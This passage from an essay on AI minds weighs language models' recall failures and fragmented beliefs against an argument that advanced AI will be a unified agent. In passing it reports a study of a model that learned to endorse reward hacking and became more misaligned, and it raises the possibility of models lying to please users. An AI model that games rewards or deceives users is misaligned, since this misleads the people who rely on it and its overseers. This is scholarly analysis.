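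The search requires a way of coming up with names. The researchers had provided one by also training the model to produce random names from the list of 120 celebrities. It also requires reliable checking, which becomes more demanding as the list gets longer. Suppose a model goes through $N$ names in random order and stops at the first one it accepts. If it always accepts the right name but wrongly accepts each of the others with probability $\varepsilon$, it succeeds with probability

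$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-\varepsilon)^k = \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{N\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 80% for 10 names but 17% for 120. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 58% for 120 names. The real model's errors need not follow this pattern, but the calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up over a long list. For a question about a king of Nepal, the model can use a short list that it has often seen, but it has no such list for "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" unless it guesses that he is a film star.

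The questions about Wikipedia contain many more clues of this kind, and reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's gap between the direct and reverse ones. However, Calderon and colleagues found that in models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered only 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

Better training may help models recall more of the knowledge stored in their weights. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt found that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. They point out that it need not be a logical argument, as long as it helps the model recall the information.

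### When the context contradicts the weights

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, also used written reasoning to extend the effects of knowledge edits. They put a new fact in the prompt after five worked examples, each with a different new fact, a question that depended on it, the reasoning in short steps, and the answer. On multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 87.3% with these examples and 20.6% with only the instruction to imagine the new fact. Adding "Think step by step" to that instruction made no difference.

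The comparison favors the method because the worked examples came from MQuAKE and a question counted as correct if the model answered any of three versions of it correctly. On RippleEdits, GPT-J did slightly worse with the method than after MEMIT edited its weights. Still, the results show that a weak model could often follow a chain of edited facts once it had seen how to write one out.

A more recent benchmark, TRACK, uses true facts that a model gets wrong or lacks. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026) presents its 1,500 problems, split equally among questions about the world, programming and mathematics. One question asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model that still names Rishi Sunak as prime minister has to use the updated fact to replace him, then work out who the new prime minister's spouse is and where that person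 was born.

The researchers first tested each model on the separate facts a problem required. Then they gave it the whole problem, either with no help or with the facts it had got wrong. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the model answered correctly and reasoned consistently with every required fact.

| Model | World, no help | World, fine-tuned on the facts | World, facts in prompt | Programming, no help | Programming, facts in prompt | Mathematics, no help | Mathematics, facts in prompt |
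|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 | 10.4 | 77.7 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | – | 70.8 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 | 86.4 |

Putting the missing facts in Qwen's prompt raised its score on questions about the world by 67 points, while fine-tuning it on the same facts raised the score by almost nothing. Llama barely benefited from either. With the facts in its prompt, it answered 34% of these questions correctly, but its reasoning was usually inconsistent with at least one of those facts. Some of its correct answers were probably coincidences, as when a former leader's spouse comes from the same place as the current leader's.

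The evidence that supplying correct facts can make performance worse is weaker than Feng and colleagues suggest. Llama's losses in programming and mathematics are about a point, well within the margin of error. Some small Qwen models lost far more on mathematics when they had the facts and also reasoned at length, but their scores fell because their written reasoning no longer matched the list of required facts. They gave more correct answers than before. The small gains in programming and mathematics are unsurprising, since the models already knew more of the facts in those subjects.

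Adding more facts to the prompt clearly hurt some models. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions at once, Qwen3 8B's score on questions about the world fell from 77.7% to 51.5%, and from 73.6% to 11.2% when it also reasoned at length. GPT-4.1-mini's score stayed at 70.8%, and the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. The longer prompts mostly added irrelevant material, so distraction probably explains these drops more than conflict does.

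Models also failed to use facts that they had gotten right beforehand, so a conflict with the weights can't explain every error. A first mistake often led to more. Depending on the subject, 8% to 15% of facts were the first to be missing from a model's reasoning, and another 8% to 32% were missing after an earlier one had failed. With the programming facts in its prompt, o4-mini's reasoning was consistent with all of them on 77% of the problems, but it also produced a working program on only 41% of the problems. Some of the failed programs would probably have failed without any conflict, because writing correct code takes more than knowing how each function works.

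## Whether these failures show a modular or fragmented mind

People also fail to use facts they know, but only some of these failures involve a divided mind. According to the integrated-agent argument, stubborn human fears and desires result from such division, so it matters whether language models' failures do too.

### Three ways to miss a known fact

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw such illusions as evidence of encapsulation, since the visual system works out apparent length without access to what the viewer has learned from the ruler. He called such systems modules, but he didn't think the whole mind consisted of them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, suggest that for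 Fodor, revising a belief required access to everything else the person believed. A belief about pop music could then bear on one about dinosaurs, for instance if both came from the same liar. The imagined machine in the integrated-agent argument has the part of the mind that revises beliefs this way, but no modules.

Fragmentation is a division among beliefs themselves. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, suggests that someone with these beliefs, when asked which way is north, might point across Nassau Street while on it but along the track while on the train. Standard theories use a single map of the world, such as one probability for each proposition, to explain everything a person does, but no single map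 explains both answers. A fragmented theory lets different beliefs guide different actions. Philosophers including Robert Stalnaker, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed such theories, partly to explain how people can fail to draw the consequences of what they believe.

Egan also includes milder cases. A friend of his was watching a film when a storm cut the power. The friend went upstairs to check email, and realized the mistake only when the computer didn't turn on. In another example, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course."

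Egan counts Lucille's case as fragmentation because the information is available for one purpose and not for another. By that definition, nearly every failure in the research on language models is fragmentation, since researchers usually check that the model can produce the fact in some other way. The word is more useful if reserved for cases like Lewis's, where conflicting beliefs guide different actions. Lucille has no rival belief about the child's name and simply fails to recall it.

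The effect of a reminder helps distinguish these cases. A reminder does not change the illusion, but it ends Lucille's difficulty at once and would have kept Egan's friend downstairs. Someone in Lewis's position has to notice the conflict and then decide which belief to give up.

### Where the model failures belong

The reversal curse is a recall failure. Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave the right name no more probability than a random one, which looks like ignorance rather than a rival belief, and a reminder in the prompt solved the problem. The chat models that could pick a name out of four options but couldn't produce it were in Lucille's position, and the explanation may be the same. "Gretl" is a cue that may lead to "the youngest child" more easily than the description leads to the name.

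Failures on two-hop questions are more like the power cut. Balesni and colleagues' models had learned whom Russ had married and where that person was born, much as Egan's friend knew that the power was out and that computers need power. But the friend could have connected the two facts with a moment's thought, whereas a standard network that must answer immediately can't send information recovered in its later layers back to earlier ones. This limit is the closest thing to encapsulation in the network's design, though the network can get around it by writing out the intermediate answer.

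The best example of fragmentation is Slocum and colleagues' inverse-cube model, which used the false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it in a critique. Similarly, Lewis's idea of which way was north depended on where he was.

A network can also be fragmented without making obvious mistakes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity, its next move changed to suit the altered board. This looked like a single internal model of the game, but later work suggested that the network relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but usually together produce a legal move.

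Encapsulation is harder to find. The closest case in behavior is probably Jose and Stastny's model, which learned to endorse reward hacking and still became more misaligned when it learned to hack. But nobody has identified a subsystem in the model that the new endorsement could not affect. Another candidate is the small model that reported a wall and then walked into it. However, reasoning before each move narrowed the gap between that model's estimated beliefs and its actions, whereas reasoning about the Müller-Lyer illusion does not change how long the lines look.

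A failed reversal is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will have anything like recalcitrant motivation, though the reversal curse is a counterexample to what premise 3 claims about beliefs. The frightened passenger knows the accident rates and is still afraid. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son isn't holding on to a belief against known evidence, because the fact isn't available when it answers, and no motive is involved. One sentence in the prompt solves the model's problem, while reading out the accident rates does little to calm the passenger.

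### How people remember pairs of words

Psychologists have tested human recall in both directions. In a typical experiment, participants study pairs of words, then see one word of each pair and try to recall the other. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, found similar accuracy in both directions, but Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models almost always failed in the reverse direction.

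Equal accuracy in both directions could come from a single two-way link or from two separate links of equal strength. Kahana therefore looked at whether people recall the *same* pairs in both directions, and they largely do. According to Caplan and colleagues (2006), success in one direction predicts success in the other nearly as well as it predicts success on a second test in the same direction.

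Even this evidence needs care. Aenugu and Huber warn that differences between people and between word pairs can make memory look symmetrical when it isn't. Suppose that every pair has two independent links. Half the pairs are easy, with a 90% chance of recall in each direction, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Participants will recall half of all pairs in each direction, and the share they recall in both will be

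$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{2} = 0.41.$$

If success in the two directions were unrelated, the share would be 0.25. The correlation is $(0.41-0.25)/0.25 = 0.64$, even though no pair has a shared link. A test of language models would have the same problem, because famous facts are easier to recall in either direction.

*The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* describes two experiments in which participants studied 30 pairs of words related in meaning and 30 unrelated pairs, then took up to eight rounds of tests. For the related pairs, however, the forward and backward links could change separately. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* explains that people seem to remember two connections between such words and can strengthen each to a different degree. Human memory may therefore also keep two entries for some associations, so the signs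 of separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found in repaired models aren't clear evidence that those models are less unified than people.

*Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found that people also recall longer sequences better in the forward direction, both with groups of three words and with longer lists. GPT-4 similarly has difficulty producing the sentence that precedes a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*. The models differ from people in failing completely in one direction. Part of the reason may be that a participant sees both words of a pair together and can think from either one to the other, while a left-to-right model is trained only to predict the later item from the earlier one.

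Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the broader claim that people keep their beliefs in separate stores and that different situations open different stores. Contradictory beliefs trigger a revision when they are in the same store, but need not when they are in different ones. Several stores can also hold copies of the same belief. Some of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one place to expect food when a bell rings, then unlearns this in another place. When it returns to the first place, the bell makes it salivate again. Such effects can survive as many as 160 trials of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the unlearning happened in a different store and left the original association unchanged.

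Zhang and colleagues' small transformer fits this description quite well, since it needed one copy of a fact to answer direct questions and another to use the fact as the second step in a chain of reasoning. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum define a store by what a person can access together, so a single store would count as two if a poor search reached only part of it. They ask what evidence could distinguish poor search from poor organization, and say they have "absolutely no idea" how to approach the question. With a neural network, researchers can at least train or alter particular layers and see what changes.

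If ordinary beliefs are also divided, premise 1 of the integrated-agent argument becomes less convincing. People usually correct an ordinary belief when someone points out a conflict, as Egan's friend did. Division alone would then not explain why a fear of flying persists.

### Coherence as a condition for belief

Some incoherence may be a reason to doubt that a system has beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make coherence one of four conditions an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. The other three are that it is accurate where the model ought to know the answer, works the same way across subjects, and guides what the model writes. Coherence includes treating "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. If a model represented the two sentences very differently, nobody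 could say what it believed. Herrmann and Levinstein regard all four conditions as matters of degree and note that people aren't perfectly coherent either.

By this standard, the reversal curse is less damaging than it first appears, because a model that can't produce Tom Cruise's name from his mother's may still be able to judge "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" correctly by starting from his name. The gravity model has a more serious problem, since it both used and rejected the same law. Some apparent incoherence also comes from the measuring tools. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy, and their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated statements.

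In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether models ought to be coherent at all. They argue that no standard of rationality applies to a model trained only to predict text, just as none applies to a toaster. The training text contains contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. Training that rewards truthful answers changes this, because truths can't contradict one another, so a model trained to give them ought to be consistent.

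Hofweber and colleagues also say what it means for such a model to believe a claim $p$ more or less strongly. They ask it whether $p$ is true and compare the total probability of replies that agree with the total probability of replies that disagree:

$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})}.$$

A model that aims at truth has a reason to make these numbers obey the laws of probability. Suppose it gives 0.6 to both $p$ and its negation. Whichever is true, its squared errors add up to $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. If it had given 0.5 to each, they would have added up to 0.50, so it would have been closer to the truth either way.

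Hofweber and colleagues don't regard a knowledge edit as a rational change of mind, because it comes from outside rather than from the model's response to evidence. But they hold that a model trained for truthfulness should still be coherent afterward, however it acquired the new belief. This partly answers the objection that edited models never properly learned their new facts. Appealing to rationality has limits, though, because a standard for what a model ought to believe doesn't give the network a way to update the related facts.

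They add that when a current model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be rational or has faithfully learned contradictory text. Contradictory text can't explain the failures with invented facts, where the training text could be perfectly consistent and the models still didn't connect what they had learned.

### What counts as the reasoner

Contradictory statements show a failure of integration only if they come from the same reasoner. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, denies that a model trained on text by people who disagree has beliefs as a whole. He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles by three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of claims, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small network trained on these articles wrote new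 ones in the style of each kind of author, in roughly equal numbers, so its articles taken together expressed no consistent view. A linear probe of the network's internal activity halfway through an article could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas concludes that in such cases beliefs belong only to the individual authors that the network models in context.

This account explains contradictions better than it explains missing links. Two authors may disagree about who directed a film, but any author who knows that Daphne Barrington directed it can also say who its director was. Andreas's network was also trained only to predict text, whereas assistants get further training that pushes them toward one character. Strong models are now fairly consistent when researchers question them repeatedly.

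In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of models' answers across prompts may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. First, each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that a model playing chess today has no interest in the poetry it was writing yesterday. Second, the varied answers might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case inconsistent statements would be evidence of lying. The second reply would preserve a unified agent, but it doesn't fit the reversal curse well, since a model that wanted to please the user would give the answer if it could.

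In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in detail for treating the conversation as the unit. Their "virtual instance" is a model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which computers run it. Attention carries information between its steps that isn't in the text. For example, when Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the line toward that word. A different model that took over halfway through would have the words written so far but not the plan to end on "rabbit".

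Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt. The "instance-persona" is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. The "model-persona" is the machinery that produces that persona in every conversation at once. They take all three candidates seriously and don't choose between them. They reject the whole model as a candidate, partly because it behaves differently from one context to another.

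People also disagree about whether there is a lasting mind at all. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the character in a conversation is an illusion, because several models may help produce it. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions six ways for an AI system to define itself, one of which includes the tools and other software around the model. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, distinguish four levels at which to count models. Beckmann and Butlin cite them for the view that different purposes call for different levels.

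The choice makes a large difference to which failures count against the reasoner.

| What the reasoner is | Failures to reverse or combine facts | Contradictions between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All belong to it | All belong to it |
| One conversation, including written reasoning | Many disappear once the model writes out the facts | Two reasoners disagree |
| One persona across all conversations | Many disappear in conversations where the model writes out the facts | One reasoner has conflicting beliefs in separate branches |
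| The model with a search tool and lasting notes | More disappear, if the search finds the right text | One reasoner disagrees with itself unless its notes settle the matter |

Beckmann and Butlin don't think the conflicting branches in the third row are a decisive objection. If two users tell the same persona incompatible things about recent events, its branches have had different experiences, much as one person has different experiences at different times.

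Counting written reasoning as part of the reasoner isn't obviously wrong, since people who need paper for long division still do the division. But if a defender of the integrated-agent argument treats the conversation as the reasoner, that reasoner ends when the conversation does. Its tendencies come from the weights, which its conclusions don't change. Any account of whether knowledge will reach an AI's lasting motives therefore has to include the weights.

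### Whether reflection would bring unity

The defender's best reply is that these divisions will fade as systems become more capable and reflect more on what they know. There is good evidence for this. Reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions, and GPT-6 Astra can follow chains of facts that earlier models could not, even without writing out the steps. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's terms, reflection could bring the contents of two stores together, and any contradiction between them would trigger a revision.

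However, something has to prompt the reflection, and the reflection has to bring up the right facts. Nothing seemed wrong to Egan's friend on the way upstairs, so the friend didn't stop to think. Even when the right fact comes up, it may not change the outcome. Slocum and colleagues' reasoning model generated the usual temperature for baking cakes but still gave the false one it had learned.

Critics can also reply that a model may state a fact on reflection while its trained dispositions stay the same. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish representations stored in the weights from those active in a particular conversation. After training, only the active ones respond to evidence. A model that reasons its way to a better view therefore improves for that conversation but starts the next one with its old tendencies. Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that further training may not remove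 the problem.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows how a model's disposition can depend on more than the text of a conversation. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that led it to adopt a persona claiming to be conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then kept the text the same but altered the stored activity from the model's own earlier turns by about 15% along one direction in some of its layers. After this change, it called itself a language model all ten times. They describe the result as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one persona. But it suggests that a model could reread and criticize everything it has written without affecting whatever sustains its behavior.

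They also cite evidence that the internal direction a model uses to mark claims as true can depend on the active persona. If so, one persona may reach a conclusion by reflection that another does not treat as true.

The defender can answer that developers could train a model on its own conclusions, so that its reflection changes its weights. Lampinen and colleagues improved recall this way, but a later experiment by the same group found that the benefit didn't extend to facts whose consequences they had left out. A system might also reflect so reliably before acting that its other tendencies rarely mattered. Beckmann and Butlin consider whether training could one day leave a model with only one accessible persona, and therefore a single mind for the whole model. The failures don't rule out such systems, but developers would have to build that unity and test for it, whereas premise 2 assumes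 that an advanced AI would have it anyway.
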